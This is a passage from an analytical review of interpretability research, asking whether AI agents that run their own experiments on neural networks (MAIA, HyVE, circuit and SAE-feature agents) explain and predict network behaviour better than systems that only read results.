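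When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone, it scored 77 per cent, but when they trained it to write out its reasoning first, it scored only about 48 per cent. They favour the explanation that the written reasoning came from the untrained model and was often unsound, so learning to imitate it did not help. This is simpler than supposing, in line with Polanyi's idea, that the model had acquired knowledge it could not put into words.

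Newer models predict better without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected and ran 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. They gave five models the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes. It was worse at predicting by how much, and its predictions explained about half the variation in outcomes. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

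Bansal and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how well an experienced engineer would have done. The tasks came from past competitions with public leaderboards, and the models' training data probably included discussions of some of them. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 per cent of the variation on one task and 39 per cent on another. The gap might exist because the training data covered one task better, or because one task is easier to predict.

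To find out what experience of a particular system adds, we have to compare a model's predictions with and without that experience. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models in nine settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of experiments it had not seen, giving it either records of other experiments from the same setting or no records.

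They measured how well the predicted order of the results matched the true order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Across five settings, the average rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidate experiments, records from the same setting cut the average loss from missing the best one by 58 per cent.

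On this task, reading records of a few hundred results from the system also helped more than using a better model or letting it reason for longer. Wang and colleagues tested 13 predictors on one small language model. The weakest predictor with records scored 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 of the strongest predictor without them. Longer reasoning raised Opus 5's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest reasoning setting.

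Past results can also mislead. Wang and colleagues tried a simple statistical method that predicts a new result from the most similar old ones. In one setting, it predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, would improve the score, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But the standard version of that system already used Muon, and the variant made the score worse. Opus 5, which had no records of past results, predicted the decline almost exactly. It had read the system's description and could take into account what the system already used. The researchers who applied the ordinary Fourier transform to multiplication networks made an error similar to the statistical method's.

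Training a model on past outcomes can help it more than showing it the records. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past comparisons of ideas matched or beat much larger general models. The predictor in *MLE-World* (2026) was trained on earlier runs of machine-learning programs and correctly predicted the printed output of 77.9 per cent of new programs, against 41.1 per cent for the best model without that training. Looking up the record of a similar program often did not show why a new program would crash, because one different line can cause a different error.

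None of these predictors chose or ran the experiments it learned from, so reading can evidently supply some of the first ability, prediction. But it matters what the model reads. The predictors that improved most read large numbers of raw outcomes, including failures, while the papers that Collins's laser builders read reported successes and left out much of the detail. The predictors' experiments were also about building and training AI systems, so it is still an open question whether a model could learn to predict patching scores in the same way. That would be harder if a network's components behave less regularly than changes to a training recipe. The studies provide little evidence on whether reading also helps a model notice faults.

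### The experimenter and the reader of its log

The laser builders handled mirrors and electrodes. An interpretability agent writes commands and gets back text, or sometimes images. For such an agent, "hands-on" could still mean carrying out the experiments itself, seeing raw results instead of summaries, or choosing what to test.

Limited evidence suggests that a model does about as well when another model runs its experiments as when it runs them itself. In the main version of TasteVal, the model under test designs experiments and reads reports from a second model that writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 4.8 do everything itself. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the expert baseline when it worked from reports and 0.80 times as efficient when it ran its own code, but the uncertainty is wide enough that either arrangement could be considerably better. Because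 the model chose the experiments in both arrangements, the comparison doesn't show how much choosing them helps.

Raw results matter more, at least in some cases. Nanda's clue about modular addition was a repeating pattern in heat maps of single neurons. An agent that asked only for each neuron's average activity would have missed it. If the agent printed a neuron's response to all 12,769 pairs of inputs, the pattern would be in the text but might be much harder to notice than in a picture.

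To isolate the effect of choosing the experiments, imagine two agents, A and B, that run on the same language model. A performs a hundred experiments on a network, choosing each one in light of the results so far. B then reads A's complete log, including every hypothesis, command and result in order. Does A know the network better than B?

If A and B were people, A might well have an advantage. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, taught people to sort objects into categories. Some participants chose which examples to see, some were given examples, and others saw the same sequence as one of the choosers. How well people learned depended on both how they got their examples and how the categories were structured, and choosers did best when a single feature separated the two categories. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of choosing. Psychologists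 have also found that people who push objects around a simulated world sometimes judge the objects' masses better than people who watch a replay.

One explanation is that people choose examples that test the hypothesis they have in mind. Someone who suspects that size determines the category might ask about two objects of nearly the same size to find the boundary. A second person who sees the same objects but suspects that angle matters learns little from them. In their review *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant (2012) argue that learning from self-chosen information is not just a special case of learning from information that happens to arrive.

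For language models the answer can be different, because a model's probabilities for the next token depend on only two things:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n;\ \theta),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens in front of it and $\theta$ stands for its weights. If A and B have the same weights and the same text in front of them, they have the same probabilities for whatever comes next. Attention heads in these models draw only on earlier tokens, so B's internal activity at each point in the log also matches A's. B even processes A's prediction before it gets to the result, as A did. A's having chosen the experiments leaves no trace anywhere except in the text.

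So a complete log would give B everything that A had gained, as long as A's weights stayed fixed. But the log could be incomplete. If developers left out A's private reasoning, B would see that A patched a certain head but not why, much like the participants who saw somebody else's examples. B might also trust the results less if the log showed that another agent did the work. Favouritism towards one's own ideas seems a smaller worry. Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about changes they had proposed than about other changes, although they judged the changes from descriptions and not in the middle of their own investigations.

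A and B might also run on different models, in which case A would have chosen experiments to settle doubts that B doesn't share. Wang's results suggest that B could still learn a lot, because the predictor in that study benefited from records of experiments it hadn't chosen.

The difference could be larger if developers trained A on its own experiments, because the training would change A's weights, while B would have only the text. But developers could also train B on A's log, and Wen's system and *MLE-World* both learned from experiments that others had run. Neither study tested whether a model learns more from training on experiments it chose itself.

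For an agent with fixed weights, then, the claim that running experiments gives familiarity with a network means that reading many results from the network gives familiarity with it, and that the agent chooses experiments worth reading about. The prediction studies offer some support for the first part. The quality of the agent's choices would matter as much to B as to A, since poor choices would leave both with a hundred uninformative results.

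Researchers could test this with four copies of one model. The first would run its own experiments on a new network, the second would read the first copy's complete log, the third would read the same log with the reasoning removed, and the fourth would read about an equal number of randomly chosen experiments. All four would take the tests of prediction, anomalies, misleading measurements and familiar patterns. If the first two scored alike and well above the fourth, the value of running experiments would come from choosing them well. A gap between the second copy and the third would show how much of that value depends on knowing why the first copy chose each experiment.

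## Whether running experiments improves an agent's explanations

Several studies make part of that four-way comparison. In each, a system runs experiments on a network, and researchers score its explanations and compare them with explanations based on less evidence or on experiments the system did not choose. The scores measure the quality of explanations, not familiarity. But if running experiments did not improve an agent's explanation of the component it studied, there would be little reason to think the agent was learning anything broader about networks.

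### Experiments without hypotheses

ACDC, the fixed pipeline mentioned earlier, treats a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. The user supplies a task, pairs of prompts, a measure of how much the output has changed, and a threshold. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the value on one edge at a time with the value from the other prompt in the pair. If the output changes by less than the threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise it restores the original value. The remaining edges form a candidate circuit.

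In the task with Mary and John, an edge from a head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence would be kept, because swapping its value lowers the model's preference for "Mary". An edge from a head that tracks punctuation would probably be removed.

A single run of ACDC can include thousands of patching experiments, far more than a person could do by hand in six weeks, but it applies the same rule to the last edge as to the first. It makes no prediction about an edge before testing it, so no result can be unexpected, and it would treat a second network the same way. This is a problem for measuring experience by the number of results a researcher has seen. Results can build familiarity only in a system that predicted something different, or at least one that uses them to make later predictions.

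ACDC also doesn't determine what the surviving components do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that methods of this kind have automated the search for circuits, while people still do most of the explaining. The circuit agents of 2026 receive a list of components and try to work out the role of each one.

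### MAIA

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced the forerunner of these agents alongside FIND, a benchmark that tests how well a system can describe a function it can only query. The agent could not look inside the systems it studied. If a function turned 2, 3 and 10 into 4, 9 and 100, for example, the agent might guess that the function squares numbers and try a negative number next.

A year later, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave an agent called MAIA access to single neurons in image-recognition networks. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images as well as text. It investigated a neuron by writing short Python programs that could find the 15 images in a large collection that activated the neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, or edit existing ones.

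MAIA often began with the 15 images. It then formed a hypothesis, made new images to test it, measured the neuron's response and revised the hypothesis. In one investigation it compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child, to see whether the neuron responded to the tie in both settings. In another it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse. It recorded results in a log it could consult later in the same investigation.

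Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier system that describes a neuron from a fixed set of images without running tests. They also asked human experts to use MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons. To score a description, they had a language model use it to predict which new images would activate the neuron, then measured the neuron's response to those images. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all three networks and were often about as good as the experts'.

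MAIA's developers also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, such as one that responds to a dog only if there is a leash in the picture. Human judges chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to the experts' 53 per cent of the time.

MILAN is a different and older model, so MAIA may have won because GPT-4V was better at describing pictures. A test with some of MAIA's tools removed is more informative, because it kept GPT-4V throughout. MAIA did worse when it had only the 15 images to look at, and also when it could make new images but not see those 15. So the experiments seem to have added something that GPT-4V could not get from the fixed images. A better image generator improved the results further, which suggests that MAIA's tools, as well as its reasoning, limited its results.

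Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to improve a network that had learned to recognise four dog breeds partly by the backgrounds in its training photographs. MAIA ran experiments on 50 of the network's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves. A classifier that used only those 22 was right on 83.7 per cent of photographs with the backgrounds switched, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original network and 75.7 per cent for a classifier that used 22 neurons picked by a standard statistical method.

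MAIA still needed supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. To limit the bias, they let it have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments. A person with hands-on familiarity would probably avoid both mistakes at least some of the time. But GPT-4V is now several generations old, so these failures are weak evidence about current agents.

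### Six published circuits

The circuit agents of 2026 study language models, and they can change a component's activity as well as the input. Haklay and colleagues tested theirs on six circuits that people had already analysed. Two of the circuits perform indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John, each in a different small model. The other four complete an acronym, choose a year later than a given year, name the colour of an object, or recall which object is in a certain box. The circuits range in size from eight to 64 attention heads.

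Both the agent and the one-shot explainer wrote a description of every component. A judge model, GPT-5, then read each description and chose the best match from the two to seven published descriptions for that circuit. The description counted as correct if the judge chose the one researchers had given that component. Haklay and colleagues ran the whole analysis three times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all and averaged 4.5 rounds of hypothesis and test per component.

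The agent did about as well as the one-shot explainer, and neither consistently matched the published analyses. The one-shot explainer read results from randomly drawn patching pairs, so this test is close to the proposed comparison between a copy that chooses its own experiments and a copy that reads randomly chosen ones. However, Haklay and colleagues did not match the number of results each system received. Taken at face value, the similar performance suggests that choosing experiments added little.

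One reason for doubt is that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could already recite some of the answers, so it had little to gain from experiments in those cases. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. It made only small errors, such as adding two heads to a group that has three in the published analysis.

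The model did not simply reproduce the published account of the IOI circuit, though. Both systems made mistakes on the circuit, their analyses never mentioned that the task was familiar, and most of their descriptions did not use the published terms. One exception was the one-shot explainer's description of one head as implementing a "name mover" pattern, which was its discoverers' name for it.

To find out how much the systems relied on the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

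$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

The system receives the true result at $\alpha = 0$ and only noise at $\alpha = 1$. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell sharply.

This shows that neither system was working from memory alone, since memory would have been just as good at $\alpha = 1$. The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because memory may have filled the gaps or the true pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the correct name. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the name has a weight of about 0.26, while the shuffled copy puts about 0.61 on some other word. In a single prompt the wrong word looks more important. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the 0.26 always falls on the correct name while the 0.61 moves around, so a system that compares ten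 prompts could still find the pattern. Either way, the one-shot explainer lost accuracy in much the same way without having run any experiments, so the test doesn't show that the agent learned anything from gathering evidence.

Guessing may have helped on the less famous circuits. In the task with boxes, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Claude stated that it did not recognise this circuit, but it described an algorithm much like the published one. A model that knows how transformers work can reason that some heads must link each object to its box and that later heads must retrieve the right object. In the terms used earlier, this reasoning draws on general intelligence and reading rather than familiarity with the network, and both systems had these equally.

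The scoring may also have missed some of what the agent learned. In the IOI task, the agent tested whether one head still worked when the sentence was about a company and its client instead of two people, and concluded that the head responds to human names but not to other entities. The one-shot explainer could not have tested this because it had only the prompts it was given. But the judge matched descriptions to a short list of published roles, so "moves the recipient's name" would score as well as "moves the recipient's name, but only if it belongs to a person".

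In some cases the published description was doubtful, so an agent could lose marks for reporting a head's behaviour accurately. Researchers had labelled one head in the second IOI circuit a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages of text, it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. Similarly, one of the heads that supposedly fetch the correct object from its box attended most to that object in only 2 per cent of 500 examples.

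Haklay and colleagues therefore also tried a measure that does not use published answers. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions barely change, the two heads probably do the same job. A good grouping puts interchangeable heads together, and they scored each grouping by comparing a head's average distance $a$ to the others in its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

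$$\text{score} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. On the original IOI circuit, the experts' grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and those of the one-shot explainer averaged −0.08. The agent also scored higher than the one-shot explainer on the second IOI circuit (0.07 versus 0.00), but slightly lower on the other three circuits that Haklay and colleagues tested this way. Scores on the same task often varied by about 0.1 between runs.

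So the near-tie cannot be entirely due to a judge that compared answers with a published list. But grouping is a coarse test. Both systems based their groupings on finished descriptions, and a detail such as the head not responding to companies would rarely change its group.

### Circuits made from known programs

Khan and colleagues avoided published circuits by using custom-built networks. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers with 163 components to explain. Each transformer began as a short program, which software compiled into a network. Further training then made the weights look more like an ordinary network's while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues could therefore check an explanation against the program instead of somebody's interpretation. They left out the two IOI circuits in the original collection because an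 agent might remember them.

One of the 84 networks takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

Khan's agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it with a causal intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. In the network that counts "x", HyVE found that the MLP layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another. It guessed that the layer detected "x". It then replaced the layer's output for "x" with its output for another letter, and did the reverse. In both cases the network behaved almost exactly as if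 the letter itself had changed.

Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's stages one at a time to see which mattered. Without observation, HyVE proposed a hypothesis before looking at the component's activity, but still tested the hypothesis. Without validation, it kept its initial hypothesis and ran no interventions. The table gives task accuracy, the share of networks for which HyVE correctly described the overall task.

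| Model running HyVE | Full procedure | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The full procedure was best for every model, but some of the differences are tiny. With 84 networks, GPT-5.4's drop of 0.03 or 0.04 amounts to about three networks, and Qwen's to one or two. When Khan and colleagues repeated the full procedure three times on 31 of the networks, the standard deviation of task accuracy between runs was as high as 0.05. Chance could therefore explain the differences for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, but it is a much less likely explanation for Claude's drop of 0.18 (about 15 networks) or Gemini's drops of 0.10 and 0.14.

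GPT-5.4 may have gained less because many of its experiments never produced a result it could learn from. Human raters judged its plans for testing hypotheses the soundest of the four, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude.

Descriptions of single components bear more directly on what an agent learned from its experiments. Khan and colleagues had two judge models score each description against the program on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the lower score. Claude scored 0.58 with the full procedure, 0.50 without observation and 0.51 without validation, and Gemini's scores were almost the same. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher without observation (0.47) than with the full procedure (0.46). Even for the models that gained most from the full procedure, removing a stage lowered the score by less than 0.1.

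Every version included some kind of experiment. The version without validation still looked at the component's activity, and the version without observation still ran interventions, so the table shows the value of adding one kind of experiment to another. It doesn't show how well a model could do from the five examples of inputs and outputs alone, which every version received. In many networks, those examples may be enough to reveal the task.

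A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, suggests that an agent can often identify a network's task without causal experiments. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same model and information as HyVE on 31 of the networks, but let it decide how to work. It intervened causally on only 15 of them. It only observed another 12, and for the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Its task accuracy was 0.767, the same as HyVE's on those networks, although HyVE described the components better.

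On all 84 networks, Claude without the observation stage scored only 0.57, well below what Claude Code scored, with little experimenting, on its 31. The comparison is rough because the two sets of networks are different. But HyVE's fixed procedure may do harm when it lacks a stage, because a hypothesis made without looking at the component can lead the model away from an answer it would have reached from the examples. Part of the benefit of observation that appears in the table may therefore come from avoiding misleading guesses.

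When Claude Code could choose which experiments to run, in about half of the cases it skipped those that distinguish a component that causes a behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct description needs a causal test before anyone should accept it as an explanation. An experienced researcher would presumably want that test too, so in these cases the agent lacked a habit that comes with familiarity, even though it had the tools.

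### A backup head in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, which can complete sums such as "12+30+7=". They gave HyVE ten components that seemed to be involved, based on other researchers' work and their own probes. They had established each component's role through their own interventions, and some mattered very little. The models that ran HyVE probably had no description of the circuit in their training data, because the paper describing it came out after their reported cut-offs.

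Claude's work on one attention head is the clearest example in these studies of an agent revising its explanation because of an experiment. The head attended mainly to the third number in the sum. HyVE first proposed that it was a main route carrying that number to the end of the sum, and predicted that ablating it would cause many errors, but the ablation caused none. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup, with no visible effect while two other heads did the same job. It ablated all three together and accuracy fell further, as the new hypothesis predicted. In Khan and colleagues' own tests, removing the two stronger heads reduced the model's accuracy to 41 per cent, and removing the backup as well reduced it to 12 per cent.

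Somebody who knows how an ablation can mislead would do this. However, backup heads are well known from the IOI circuit, so Claude may have got the idea from its training text. In that case, it would have learned from the experiment when to apply something it had read. Familiarity may partly consist of this in people too, but one episode can't show whether Claude would be more suspicious of the next harmless ablation.

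Three human raters judged each model's final descriptions of ten components. Claude had eight correct and two partly correct, and GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini had one correct and seven wrong, although it had the highest task accuracy on the 84 small networks. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's output resembled the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's results suggest that a model can do well on small artificial circuits and still explain a natural one poorly.

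### Revising explanations of features

Other agents explain features instead of components. The usual method writes an explanation in a single pass over the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* instead has an agent repeatedly propose an explanation, write new text to test it, measure how strongly the feature responds, and revise the explanation. For SAE features that are hard to interpret, the paper reports that this predicts a feature's activity 7.7 per cent more accurately than existing single-pass methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to respond to words that express parallel ideas.

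The gain might be smaller on an average feature than on these hard ones, where a single pass has probably failed and a second attempt has more room to help. Still, researchers would most want help with hard features, and writing new text could provide it. For example, the strongest examples of a feature that responds to parallel ideas could be about any subject, so a reader who saw only those examples might look for a common topic and find none. An agent can write two sentences on one topic, make only one of them parallel in structure, and compare the feature's responses.

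*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single-pass explanation of a feature and revises it up to four times. At each step, the agent writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not, then runs them through the network. Each version of the explanation is scored on seven measures, including how well a language model can use it to pick out activating texts and how much the feature's activity differs between the two sets. The version with the best average rank becomes the final explanation.

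With Claude Sonnet 4, a revised explanation beat the single-pass one for 83.3 per cent of 60 features. The figure was 79.2 per cent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5 per cent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on a single pass.

But as many as four revised versions competed against one original. If all five were equally good and the winner was a matter of luck, a revised version would win 80 per cent of the time. Gemini's figure is almost exactly that. Claude's is slightly higher, but with 60 features the difference amounts to two, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. The wins were also spread fairly evenly. With Claude, the original won for 16.7 per cent of features and the four successive revisions for 16.7, 21.7, 21.7 and 23.3 per cent. The percentages therefore do not show that an average revision was better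 than the original. (If the agent often stopped before four revisions, luck would favour the revised versions less, and the results would look somewhat better for revision.)

Individual cases are more persuasive. The single-pass explanation of one feature was that it responded to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Through testing, the agent found a condition that the single pass had missed. All four revised explanations were that the feature responded to informal French in such contexts, and all four ranked above the original. For another feature, the original explanation about medical research still ranked second of five, and the competing explanations still conflicted, so the agent reported that the feature probably had more than one meaning.

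To measure the average benefit, researchers could compare the original explanation with only the final revision, on new texts that neither had influenced. They could also have a language model write five explanations without any testing and pick the best by the same seven measures. If that explanation did as well as the revised one, the benefit would come from having several attempts rather than from the results of earlier tests.

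### Why the results differ

Experiments helped in most of the studies but made no clear difference in Haklay's. Much of this disagreement comes from what the experimenting agent was compared with. MILAN and the single-pass feature explainers were given only the images or texts that activated a neuron or feature most. They had no examples of similar inputs that failed to activate it, so they could easily describe it too broadly. Haklay's one-shot explainer already had attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results for ten prompts, and lacked only the ability to choose the next experiment.

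The studies therefore test different things. Those that found a benefit mostly show that a model explains a component better when it has more kinds of evidence about that component. This is unsurprising and fits the prediction studies, in which records of past results helped models that had not chosen the experiments. Only Haklay's study comes close to testing whether choosing the experiments helps, and the agent's choices there were little better than random ones.

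Prior knowledge affects the results in the same direction. Claude could recite the IOI circuit and guess the box circuit, so both of Haklay's systems started near the answer. The SAE features and Khan's networks had no famous published explanations, so explaining them depended more on evidence. But prior knowledge cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from HyVE's extra stages on networks it could not have memorised.

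The scoring methods also differ. Haklay's judge chose from at most seven published descriptions, so a rough idea of a head's role would often be enough to pick the right one. Predicting which new texts will activate a feature is more demanding, because an explanation that is slightly too broad will lead to wrong predictions. Follow-up experiments are mainly useful for finding where an explanation is too broad. An agent discovers that a head ignores companies, or that a feature requires French, by testing cases that the original examples left out. Predictive scoring is therefore more likely to detect any real benefit from choosing experiments.

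A fairer test would combine the strengths of these studies by using networks with no published analysis, giving the one-shot explainer as many results as the agent collects, and scoring both by how well their explanations predict the outcomes of new interventions. On the present evidence, running experiments probably improves an agent's explanation when it would otherwise have only a few examples to go on. It is uncertain whether letting the agent choose the experiments adds anything.

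### Knowing a component and knowing networks

Even a clear benefit from running experiments would not mean that the agent was familiar with networks. When HyVE patches an MLP layer and finds that the layer detects "x", the finding is in its context, and it can use that to write a better description. Similarly, a person who looks up a town's population can state it without knowing the town any better. The invented researcher, by contrast, could look at a neuron she had never seen and have some idea of how it would behave.

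To find out whether an agent gains this familiarity, researchers would have to test it on components it has not yet examined. If it does, its predictions should be better for the tenth head in a circuit than for the first, or it should need fewer experiments to reach an equally good explanation. None of these studies reports such a comparison, and their designs would make one difficult. Haklay's agent analysed every component independently, so it could not use its findings about one head to study the next. HyVE does receive the roles it has already established in the same circuit, but Khan's circuits have fewer than two components on average, so it has few earlier findings to use.

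HyVE's records could still provide part of the evidence. Before each intervention, HyVE records the result its hypothesis predicts. Khan and colleagues used these predictions to decide whether to keep a hypothesis, but researchers could also score their accuracy and check whether it improves from the first component to the last. They could start with the Llama circuit, which has ten components. They would have to present the components in different orders, because the later ones might be easier to predict.

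## How well agents interpret their own measurements

Familiarity with a system shows partly in how a person reads its results. The invented researcher would double-check a perfect score, and she would not conclude from one harmless ablation that a head does nothing. An agent that misreads a result may lack this familiarity, but it may also have been careless, or its tools may not have provided the measurement it needed. An examiner can distinguish missing familiarity from carelessness by showing the same model the same results again and asking it to look for mistakes. If it finds the mistake, it had the knowledge but failed to use it.

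### Searching an SAE for a concept

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, had agents search a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the feature that best represents a given concept. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and each had 131,072 features. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts, such as cats, Portuguese and tax filing, with three concepts tested at two layers.

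The agents had one measuring tool, which took up to 64 texts at a time and returned either the most active features or the activity of features the agents named, with each feature's rank in the whole SAE. They could run as many rounds as they liked within an hour before submitting one feature. Ten agents attempted every task three times, without internet access.

Tan and colleagues then scored each submission on 20 texts the agent had not seen. Eight expressed the concept, eight were easy to confuse with it (such as English sentences about Portuguese), and four were unrelated. They compared the submission with a reference feature they call the Expert.

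The rank score measures how prominent a feature is on texts that express the concept. It is twice the reference feature's average rank, divided by the sum of the reference's and the submission's average ranks, times 100. If the reference ranks 13th on average and the submission 39th, the submission scores 50. The selectivity score is based on the chance that a text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a control text does, with 50 per cent scoring 0, 75 per cent scoring 50, and 100 per cent scoring 100.

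For the steering score, Tan and colleagues steered the model with the feature while it answered 20 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. From the average rating, they subtracted the average for the unmodified model or for steering with a random direction, whichever was higher. The steering score is this difference as a percentage of 4. The overall score is the average of the steering score and the other two scores.

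| | Overall | Selectivity | Steering | Texts written per search | Features tested per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference feature | 85.56 | 98.92 | 57.75 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 38.9 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 51.2 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 37.5 | 16.1 |
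| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 115.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 51.4 | 22.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 87.9 | 21.9 |

The best agents came close to the reference on selectivity but reached little more than half its steering score. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after writing about 39 texts per search, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 and came seventh. Tan and colleagues conclude that how much an agent searched mattered less than whether it wrote informative counterexamples and read the results accurately.

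The table supports the first half of that conclusion. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation between the number of texts written and overall score is about −0.2, close to no relation. The evidence for the second half comes from individual cases, and one comparison counts against it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the reference feature about equally often, in 25 and 24 of their 60 searches. Opus tested it directly and then chose something else in another 27 searches, while Sonnet did so in nine. In 21 searches, Sonnet saw the reference among its results and never tested it. Opus experimented more thoroughly, yet their overall scores differed by less than half a point.

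### Portuguese and cats

In one search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote a passage about a trip to the bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. This was a good experiment because only the language changed. The feature it was considering had an activity of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Opus 5 submitted the feature even though it was more active on the English version than on the Portuguese.

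The feature was inactive or nearly inactive on three of the eight Portuguese sentences in the evaluation, and steering with it produced no Portuguese. On the other five sentences it was more active than on any control, so Opus 5 may have seen more encouraging results elsewhere in its search. But the English result should have made it doubt the feature. This looks like carelessness, since seeing that 4.50 is larger than 3.81 requires no experience with SAEs.

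The same model, Opus 5, did better when looking for a feature for cats. It found one with an activity of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill, then tested it on texts that contain the letters "cat" but don't mention the animal. The feature's activity was 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so Opus 5 rejected it and chose the reference feature, whose activity on those texts was 1.27 and 0.

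Tan and colleagues say that the rejected feature detects the letters "cat", but this explanation may be wrong. All the texts they report for it in this task contain those letters. In the Portuguese task, which used the same layer, Kimi K3 found a feature with the same number, 19127. Its activity was 35.33 on an English passage about buying fruit and vegetables, which doesn't contain the letters "cat". If the two tasks used the same SAE, this feature probably responds to many kinds of text.

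Opus 5 was therefore right to reject the feature, but testing it on an ordinary sentence without those letters would have shown that the feature had little to do with cats or spelling. Someone who had worked with this SAE for weeks might have recognised feature 19127, as Olah recognised neurons he had memorised. Of all the agents' readings in this benchmark, this one is the most likely to reflect a lack of familiarity.

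GLM-5.2 made a mistake more like the Portuguese one. While looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, it wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who drinks occasionally. The feature it chose had an activity of 70.25 on this text, but GLM-5.2 called this negligible in its report. It had thought of the right control, so it had the idea that the format of a medical record might mislead it. When Tan and colleagues steered with the feature, Gemma responded to a request to introduce itself by giving the history of a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure.

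### What the gap to the reference means

No person did these searches under the same conditions, so despite the reference's name, the results don't show that the agents lost to a human expert. Tan and colleagues took the cat feature from Neuronpedia, a public website, and chose others by checking candidates against the evaluation texts. They later used the same texts for scoring, which gave the reference an advantage on selectivity.

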